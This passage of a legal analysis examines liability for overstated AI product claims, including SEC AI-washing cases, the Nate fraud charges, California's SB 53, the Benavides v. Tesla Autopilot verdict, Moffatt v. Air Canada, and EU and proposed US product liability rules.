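US food and drug law is much stricter with executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to prevent the violation and did not. The same statute bans false labelling of medical devices, so an executive could in principle be prosecuted over a diagnostic AI's label without having read it. Few people would want that rule for every advertisement, since the chief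 executive of a large company can't personally check them all.

### Adding up what employees know

Fraud requires a guilty state of mind, usually knowledge that a statement is false or recklessness about whether it is true. If only the engineers know the 81% figure and only the copywriter knows what the brochure says, it is unclear whether the company knows the brochure is misleading.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer cashed several cheques at once with a single teller, each for less than $10,000 but totalling more, and the bank filed no reports. Under the instruction, if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.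 The court reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability by doing so.

Critics accept that facts can be combined but deny that innocent states of mind can add up to a guilty one. The engineers' knowledge of the ward result and the copywriter's knowledge of the brochure do not together produce an intention to cheat hospitals. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997) that courts had not really combined states of mind in this way. In the bank's case, the jury also had evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, which is culpable in itself.

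Later courts have mostly been wary of combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), a contractor had certified to a federal agency that it had no conflicts of interest, while employees in different parts of the company knew about different business relationships. An appeals court rejected the jury instruction on collective knowledge because jurors could have used it to find fraud by adding together pieces of innocent knowledge. In investor lawsuits, some courts look for one official who both made the statement and knew it was false. Judge Richard Posner suggested an exception in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs and the true number was zero, one could infer that somebody senior knew, even without identifying the person.

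This exception would help with a product that doesn't work at all, but much less with a gap between 96% and 81%, which a careless company could easily overlook. The critics seem right about fraud, which carries a stigma that a disorganised company does not deserve. But accepting their view gives companies a reason to keep departments apart. Deception law largely removes that reason, because the FTC can stop the brochure without showing that anyone knew it was misleading.

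### The SEC's AI washing cases

The SEC's first AI washing cases did not depend on showing that anyone had lied. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, said that it used its clients' data to make its AI smarter, so that it could predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it claimed and that Global Predictions had misrepresented its use of AI. The firms paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

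Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) lists a charge under section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act. Negligence is enough to violate that section, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone at either firm knew the statements were false. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that the SEC also faulted both firms for lacking proper procedures to prevent such misstatements. An adviser that lets its marketers write about AI without review can therefore break the law both by making a false claim and by lacking procedures to prevent it.

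In January 2025, the SEC brought its first AI washing case against a public company, accusing Presto Automation of overstating what its voice AI could do at restaurant drive-throughs. According to StoneTurn, a consultancy, the SEC compared Presto's statements with the system's performance data and found that the system involved substantial human work and that another company owned the speech technology Presto had used. State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability* adds that Presto had no established process for checking the accuracy of its public filings.

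The SEC has also pursued individuals. It alleged that the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising technology company, had fabricated results for software that detects fake ad views. The company told investors that the software prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, although it had analysed no real data. Quinn Emanuel reports that the executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

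### The charges against Nate's founder

Albert Saniger founded Nate, whose app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. The SEC (2025) alleges in its complaint that engineering leads told Saniger they had no working AI, and that he ordered the engineers not to tell other employees how its development was going. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. Contractors in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders by hand.

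In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021, an employee confirmed in a message to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC also alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure investors' test purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of investors whose orders staff should process promptly.

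If the allegations are true, Saniger had the engineers' results and also controlled the pitch decks, so no one has to add up what different employees knew. Keeping the engineers and marketers apart would have protected the marketers, who could honestly say they did not know, and strengthened the case against him. The SEC says he had "ultimate authority" over the deck used in the second funding round. This echoes *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the person who "makes" a statement, under the main rule against securities fraud, is the one with ultimate authority over it. That resembles holding whoever approved the claim responsible. But in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court held that a banker who knowingly emailed investors false statements supplied by his boss could be liable too, so a salesman who knows a claim is false can be liable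 even if someone else approved it.

The engineers who allegedly waited behind the scenes are harder to excuse morally than the copywriter in the transcription example, because they knew the demonstration was false. Thompson accepts compulsion as an excuse, but fear of losing a job excuses them only partly. The complaint and the indictment charge only Saniger.

His lawyers may point to the qualifications in his emailed answer. He wrote that the figures covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base representative of the whole world, so he could say he was describing how the software should perform in principle. That reading is strained, because the person he was replying to had asked how often humans were needed.

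Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the terms of his $250,000 bond let him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel described the case as the first over AI disclosures to move towards trial instead of settling. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was scheduled for November 5.

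A recent trial over trading software gives some idea of how prosecutors prove what a founder knew. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that in August 2026 a California jury found that Japheth Dillman had deceived investors in his cryptocurrency company by saying its automatic trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. According to Law360's *Crypto Co. Founder's Atty Tells Jury Biz Partner Lied, Not Him*, Dillman's lawyer had told the jury that Dillman was not trying to cheat anyone and that the co-founder was lying.

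### The staged Tesla video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, by then the director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash and described how Tesla had made the video. Claims Journal reports that the team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand and that drivers had to take control during test runs. A test car also hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy testified that the video did not show how the Autopilot in cars then on sale performed.

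He said Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked the team for the demonstration, which was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system". Musk's emails partly support this. According to Carscoops, he told the team that it was "fine to hardcode some of it" and that he would tell the world what the car "will" be able to do, not what it could do on delivery. But the caption was in the present tense, and Musk tweeted that "Tesla drives itself". Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports that Musk dictated the opening text.

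Musk, the chief executive, had written the qualification down and then published a claim without it, so he bears most of the responsibility. With the transcription tool, by contrast, the qualification disappeared as the claim passed from engineers to marketers. Elluswamy was a software engineer on the Autopilot team when Tesla made the video, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, and building a prototype to show what might be possible is ordinary engineering. An engineer in that position becomes responsible on learning that the company will present the prototype as the product, and should then object or at least ask for a caption that mentions the mapped route.

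### False statements about catastrophic risk

A developer can also mislead people about how dangerous its model is, by overstating its safeguards or understating what the model can do. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned such statements by the developers of the largest models. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a "frontier developer" may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own published safety framework.

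The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a chemical weapon or evading its developer's control. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that frontier models are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. The ban doesn't cover claims about a model trained with less computing power, however capable the model is.

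Unlike ordinary deception law, SB 53 exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption raises the problem of many hands again. Suppose a spokeswoman tells reporters that a model can't help anyone make a chemical weapon, while the safety team has results suggesting that it can. If nobody told her, she spoke in good faith, but it is hard to call her statement reasonable if she didn't ask the people who tested the model. The law does not specify whose knowledge counts, so a court may have to decide whether the safety team's results defeat the company's claim of good faith.

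The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and only California's attorney general can seek it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

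In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released the model GPT-5.3 Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", and the allegation remains unproven.

### Reviewing claims before publication

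A company can deal with much of the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong, by deciding who must check a claim and who must approve it. For the transcription brochure, a workable procedure might be:

1. The copywriter attaches to each factual claim the test that supports it.
2. An engineer who knows that test reads the finished page, including the pictures, and writes down anything a ward manager might wrongly conclude from it.
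3. One named manager, who can see the engineer's comments and has the power to stop publication, approves the page.
4. The approval lapses when the model changes or when complaints cast doubt on the claim.

The second step matters most because the same person sees both the test results and the brochure. An engineer who sees only a spreadsheet of claims might approve "96% of words correct in dictation" without knowing that the designer has put it beside a photograph of a crowded ward. The procedure also creates a record, which protects an engineer who objected and makes it much harder for the manager to claim not to have known.

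The best evidence on reviewing marketing claims before publication comes from drug advertising. The British pharmaceutical industry's code has long required qualified signatories to certify promotional material before a company uses it. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examined complaints in Britain and Sweden from 2004 to 2012 and found an average of more than one breach a week in each country. Certification clearly does not stop misleading promotion, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more there would be without certification.

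Sign-off by top executives has not clearly worked better. In 2002 the SEC made the chief executives of large American companies swear to the accuracy of their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the certifications had no significant effect on share prices, which suggests that investors learned little from them. An executive's signature probably adds less than a check by someone who understands the test.

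### Whistleblowers and professional codes

An engineer whose objection is unsuccessful may want to report the problem. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with a director whom an employee has accused in it.

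These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but the transcription company's copywriter and an engineer who only measures word accuracy would not. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of any law. The legislature dropped contractors from SB 53's protection late in the process, according to the Assembly's analysis.

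Employees exposed 17% of the 216 alleged frauds at large American companies studied in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But 82% of the employees whom the researchers could identify were dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The SEC also pays rewards, so an engineer at a company like Nate might profit from coming forward, but the FTC has traditionally had no such scheme for people who report false claims in a brochure.

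Professional societies ask engineers to speak up about problems but offer no reward for it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, tells members in its 2018 code to disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate people. Deliberately making a false or misleading claim violates the code. The ACM can expel members who do this, but software engineers don't need to be members to work.

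In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas at work, and explicitly told some of them to consider the ACM code. Those participants' decisions did not differ noticeably from the others'. But nobody in the study had to refuse a real manager, a situation in which an engineer might find it useful to point to a written rule.

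## Sharing liability when an oversold system causes injury

Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams", the transcription tool writes "fifty", and a nurse who has heard that she can stop checking the notes gives the patient the wrong dose. The FTC could act against the reseller's pitch even if it had hurt nobody, but the patient has to connect the pitch to the injury to win damages. This is hard because the patient has probably never heard of the tool, let alone relied on a claim about it. US law offers several ways to sue over a false claim, and they differ mainly in whose reliance counts.

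### Four routes from a claim to damages

In a suit for negligent misrepresentation, the injured person argues that the seller carelessly said something false. Some states, including Florida, let people sue only if they relied on the statement themselves. Others follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, which can also let people sue when someone else relied on a false statement and put them in physical danger as a result. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a former colleague despite complaints of sexual misconduct. The California Supreme Court let a student who alleged that he had molested her at his new school sue the officials. She had never seen the references, but the school had relied on them when it hired him. By that reasoning, the patient could sue the reseller because the hospital and the nurse relied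 on the pitch.

A seller can also give an express warranty without using the word "warranty". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, a factual statement about a product is a warranty if it becomes part of "the basis of the bargain", whether or not the seller believed it. Courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the statement. The code's official commentary treats the statement as part of the bargain unless the seller proves otherwise, but many courts still require some evidence that the buyer knew of it. States also differ on who besides the buyer may sue. Florida protects the buyer's household, guests and employees, so a nurse who pricked herself on her employer's badly made syringe might qualify, but her patient probably would not. It is also unsettled whether software used over the internet counts as goods.

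Under Section 402B of the Restatement, which covers advertising, a seller who misrepresents an important fact about a product to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the claim, even if the seller was neither dishonest nor careless. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), a 13-year-old boy was practising with the "Golfing Gizmo", a ball on an elastic cord with "Completely safe ball will not hit player" printed on its packaging. The ball hit him in the head and caused brain damage, and the California Supreme Court held the sellers liable.

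An injured person can sue even if someone else relied on the claim. In the Restatement's example, a husband buys a car because of what the seller says about its brakes, and his wife drives it without ever hearing the claim. His reliance is enough for her to sue. The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Crocker v. Winthrop Laboratories* (1974), where a drug company had assured doctors that a painkiller was not addictive and a patient became addicted and died. The case resembles the ward example because the professional believed the claim and the patient was harmed. But the Restatement leaves open whether section 402B protects a bystander who never used the product, and not every state has adopted the section.

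Product liability, the fourth route, concerns the condition of the product rather than the truth of a statement. A product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising helps create that expectation. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court kept this test partly because manufacturers help shape what consumers expect. The victim has to prove that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone in particular believed an advertisement.

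| Route | What the seller did wrong | Whose reliance counts |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessly made a false statement | The victim's in Florida; in states such as California, another person's can be enough if the danger is physical |
| Express warranty | Sold goods that did not match a factual statement | Courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied; other victims can sue only if state law extends the warranty to them |
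| Section 402B | Misrepresented an important fact to the public, even innocently | The victim's, or that of the buyer who passed the product on |
| Product liability | Sold a product less safe than people could expect | Nobody's |

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The difference between these routes decided which claims reached the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which produced the first federal jury verdict over a fatal crash involving Autopilot. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot along an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her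 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The facts look bad for McGee. He admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which at 62 mph gave him about 11 seconds to react. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he overrode it. But the car also detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it did not sound an alarm or brake.

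McGee settled with the victims, who also sued Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party rather than someone in the Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo had bought nothing from the company and had no reason to rely on its advertising.

### Why two claims failed before trial

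In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed two of the four claims. One alleged a manufacturing defect, which requires a product to differ from its intended design, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car did. They argued that the law might come to treat mistakes in AI software as manufacturing defects, but Bloom held that they still needed proof, even though the technology was new. When every copy of a model makes the same kind of mistake, a victim will usually have to claim that the design itself is defective.

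The other claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiffs argued that McGee's reliance on Tesla's statements was enough, and cited *Bridge v. Phoenix Bond* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court let businesses sue over false statements made to somebody else. Bloom replied that *Bridge* concerned fraud, and that Florida holds a careless speaker responsible to fewer people than a fraudulent one because carelessness is less blameworthy. She concluded that Tesla owed Benavides Leon and Angulo no duty to get its statements right, because nobody had shown that the statements reached them.

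Even under California's broader rule, the claim would have been hard to prove. There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's staged 2016 video or heard Elon Musk's promises, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. But he recalled getting his ideas about Autopilot from information on the car and probably from online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel.

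A driver's own claim is easier to connect to the advertising. Genesis Mendoza died in California in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a parked fire engine. His brother, a passenger, was badly hurt. In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the misrepresentation claims continue. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled the case confidentially in September 2026, so no jury decided whether the advertising had caused the crash.

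### How the marketing still reached the jury

Bloom let the claims for defective design and failure to warn go to trial, and Tesla's marketing mattered to both. Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn drivers of an obvious danger, because everyone knows a driver must watch the road. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether drivers know that it is dangerous to count on Autopilot to avoid a collision. They may not, even though they know that distraction is dangerous.

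Whether that danger was obvious depends on what a reasonable person would have known, so Tesla's public statements were relevant. Musk had claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. He had also said that with radar-based braking, the car would know not to hit any object, even "an alien spaceship". Two days before the crash, he said that Autopilot would have to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months or so, and asked how much safer than a person it had to become before drivers could stop monitoring the car. Bloom noted that whether McGee had personally heard or relied on any of these statements was irrelevant to whether the danger was obvious. So although the lack of reliance defeated the misrepresentation claim, it did not keep the marketing out of the trial.

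McGee's own knowledge still mattered, because a company need not warn people of a danger they already understand. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. Bloom held that jurors could reasonably conclude that McGee accepted responsibility for the car without understanding how likely Autopilot was to fail.

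Tesla's warnings did not settle the matter either. Tesla told McGee on the car's screen to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not that he could kill someone if he didn't. Under Florida law, that message is an instruction rather than a warning. For the transcription tool, "always check the notes" would be an instruction, while "unchecked notes have contained wrong doses, which can kill" would be a warning. The owner's manual did describe the danger, but McGee had not read it. That would normally defeat a claim about an inadequate warning, because he would not have seen better wording. But the plaintiffs' expert said Tesla had made the electronic manual hard to use, so the jury could consider whether Tesla was partly to blame for his not reading it.

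There was less evidence about the name than one might expect. The same expert conceded that she had no study showing that "Autopilot" confused users, although the insurers' telephone survey had already found that the name affected what drivers thought was safe. Bloom cited a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. She called that number significant, which seems to overstate it, though a misunderstanding among 7% of drivers could still cause many crashes.

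The design claim rested on missing safeguards as well as advertising. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla already had data on McGee's habits. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned it on again. Overselling the system and failing to restrict its use reinforce each other here, because drivers who trust it too much are the most likely to need the restrictions.

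### The verdict and the sums

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) puts the compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. In Florida, each party at fault generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owes 33% of the total, or about $42.6 million. The victims can't collect McGee's share of about $86.4 million from Tesla, regardless of how much he settled for.

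The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The percentages of fault do not reduce that sum, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

Nobody can know how much Musk's statements influenced the $200 million punitive award. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, attributes the award to the power of marketing evidence to anger a jury. Bloom cited Tesla's public statements when she let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, but Tesla (2025) writes in its motion to overturn the verdict that she later agreed its marketing was irrelevant to those damages. By that account, the plaintiffs had to justify the damages by how Tesla developed Autopilot and responded to earlier accidents. The jurors had still heard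 Musk's statements, which Tesla gives as one reason for a new trial.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The appeal appears to still be pending as of early December 2026.

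Tesla mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. It adds that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, and that if the verdict stands, companies will leave out safety features for fear that reckless drivers will misuse them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups develop this argument in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They contend that ordinary consumers could not have expected features that were not widely available. Some of those features also create risks, since a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for nothing and cause a crash behind it.

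The victims argue that an injury can have more than one cause. Bloom had accepted before trial that a jury could blame both McGee, for looking away, and Tesla, for a design that encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. In Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the victims' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, attributes the verdict to Autopilot and to Tesla's "misrepresentations of its capabilities".

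The victims seem to have the better argument on compensation. Florida's test concerns how safely people expect a product to perform, and Tesla's chief executive had told the public that the car would brake for practically anything solid. The Chamber is right that few buyers in 2019 expected a camera to watch their eyes, but the test does not turn on which parts buyers expect a product to contain. A company that raises expectations above the industry's standard has a weak claim to be judged by that standard alone. Causation is harder for the victims to prove, because their experts could not say for certain that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road in a better-designed car.

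Tesla's position on punitive damages is much stronger. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which for a carmaker means a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let another driver's family seek punitive damages over Autopilot, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that *Banner* should govern this case too, especially because the jury put most of the blame on McGee. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the victims in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted where drivers used Autopilot.

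The Florida court in *Banner* also reasoned that it would be wrong to punish Tesla for leaving out technology that nobody had built and that the company had never advertised. That reasoning seems to allow punishing a company that did advertise a capability its product lacked. But if Bloom excluded marketing from the question of punitive damages, as Tesla says, the victims may be unable to make this argument.

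The Eleventh Circuit could also keep the punitive damages but reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages, but the parties dispute whether to multiply the full $129 million or only Tesla's share. The award is within the $387 million cap based on the full amount, but far above the cap of about $128 million based on Tesla's share. Tesla argues for the lower cap and also claims that the US Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages here. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

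| Possible outcome | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court upholds the whole award | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |

Tesla has also asked for lower compensatory damages, partly because the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had requested $54 million. It could still win outright or get a new trial.

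### A user who ignored the warnings

A jury's percentages measure blame more than cause. The crash wouldn't have happened if McGee had watched the road, and on the victims' theory it probably wouldn't have happened if Tesla had designed Autopilot differently. On that theory, both his inattention and Tesla's design were necessary, so causation alone can't produce a split of 67 to 33. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, courts should consider both how aware each party was of the risk it created and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm.

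Under that approach, McGee deserves a large share of the liability. He knew he had to stop at signs, and he had received five audible warnings on that drive alone. But a seller should not get full credit for a warning that its own advertising encouraged people to ignore. A nurse who has been told for months that checking is unnecessary is less to blame for skipping it than one who has heard only "check every dose". The first nurse's share should grow if she has already caught the tool writing wrong doses and keeps signing its notes unread, because she has better evidence of its reliability than the sales pitch.

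The user's share of the fault matters more when the user is also the victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so McGee's 67% share only limited how much of their loss Tesla had to pay. If McGee had been injured, his fault would have reduced his damages. A driver who was 67% to blame could still recover the other 33% in California, but would now recover nothing in Florida, where a 2023 law bars most claims by people who are more than half responsible for their own injuries. Under that law, a company that oversells a product may owe nothing to a customer who is injured while misusing it, even if it would owe millions to a bystander injured by the same misuse.

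### A business that trusted its vendor

Businesses that deploy an AI tool often did not build it and may have believed false claims about it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that this is not a defence to a customer's claim. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, as another page of its website explained.

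Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that he had relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal found that he had, and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him C$812, including interest and fees.

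The decision binds no other court, and it concerned a fare rather than an injury. The tribunal also did not consider whether a vendor had misled Air Canada, because the airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked. But the principle is sensible, because the customer deals only with the airline, which chose the tool and can bargain with its supplier.

A hospital is usually responsible for its nurses' negligence and also has its own duty to use equipment with reasonable care. It may have met that duty if it read a convincing report of ward tests, ran a short trial and found nothing wrong, even though the report was false. The reseller's lie is a weak excuse if the hospital put the tool on 30 wards after only a sales lunch.

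Suppose a court values the patient's injury at $1 million and blames the reseller for 50%, the hospital for 40% and the product builder for 10%. If the reseller has no money or insurance, the patient collects only $500,000 in a state where each party pays just its own share. In a state with joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, so the hospital and the builder have to cover the reseller's half. That seems fairer to the patient but harsher on the builder, which may have reported the 81% figure honestly. It also gives hospitals and builders a reason to avoid resellers that can't pay for the harm their exaggerations cause. The hospital can try to recover its money from the reseller for breach of warranty, which is another reason to write the accuracy figure into the contract.

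### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union chose the rule that protects the victim in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software, even when customers use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its presentation, such as labelling and instructions.

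The 1985 directive already listed presentation as a factor, and lawyers have generally understood it to include advertising. More importantly, AI developers can no longer argue under the new directive that software is not a product. The test is what the public at large may expect, so the victim need not have seen the presentation or relied on it. According to the new directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

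A firm that sells another's product under its own name counts as a manufacturer. If the transcription tool is defective, the injured patient could therefore claim the full loss from either the builder or a white-label reseller. An ordinary reseller is generally liable only if it fails to identify the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of being asked. If the builder describes the tool honestly and an ordinary reseller exaggerates, the builder would argue that the reseller's pitch was not part of the builder's presentation of the product, and the patient might have to sue the reseller under national negligence law.

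Unlike Florida law, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the injury. On the facts of *Benavides*, Tesla would owe the two victims all of their compensation, not 33%, and could then try to recover part of it from McGee. If McGee himself were the victim, a court could reduce or refuse his damages because of his own fault. The total would almost certainly be lower than in Florida, because the directive provides for no punitive damages and European awards for pain and suffering are usually far smaller.

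The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for work. It covers lost or corrupted data only if the victim did not use the data for work. It does not cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare. A hospital that merely wasted money on a poor tool would still have to rely on its contract.

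### The AI LEAD Act

The United States has no federal law that treats AI systems as products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do so and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The grounds would include careless design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, so a false accuracy claim could itself support a case. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights under the Act.

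Under the bill, a business that deploys an AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The hospital in the ward example did neither, so the patient would mainly have a claim against the developer. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a reseller that changed only the sales pitch, the firm most at fault in that example.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Some state legislators want to limit liability instead. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems, including for punitive damages, stalled in committee in March 2026, as 快科技 reports, but its sponsor could introduce it again.

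## What enforcement has achieved and what further rules would add

Damages are available only after someone has been harmed, but a consumer protection agency can act as soon as a false claim appears. The FTC has done so repeatedly since 2024, mostly against small firms that could repay little of what their customers lost.

### The FTC's cases so far

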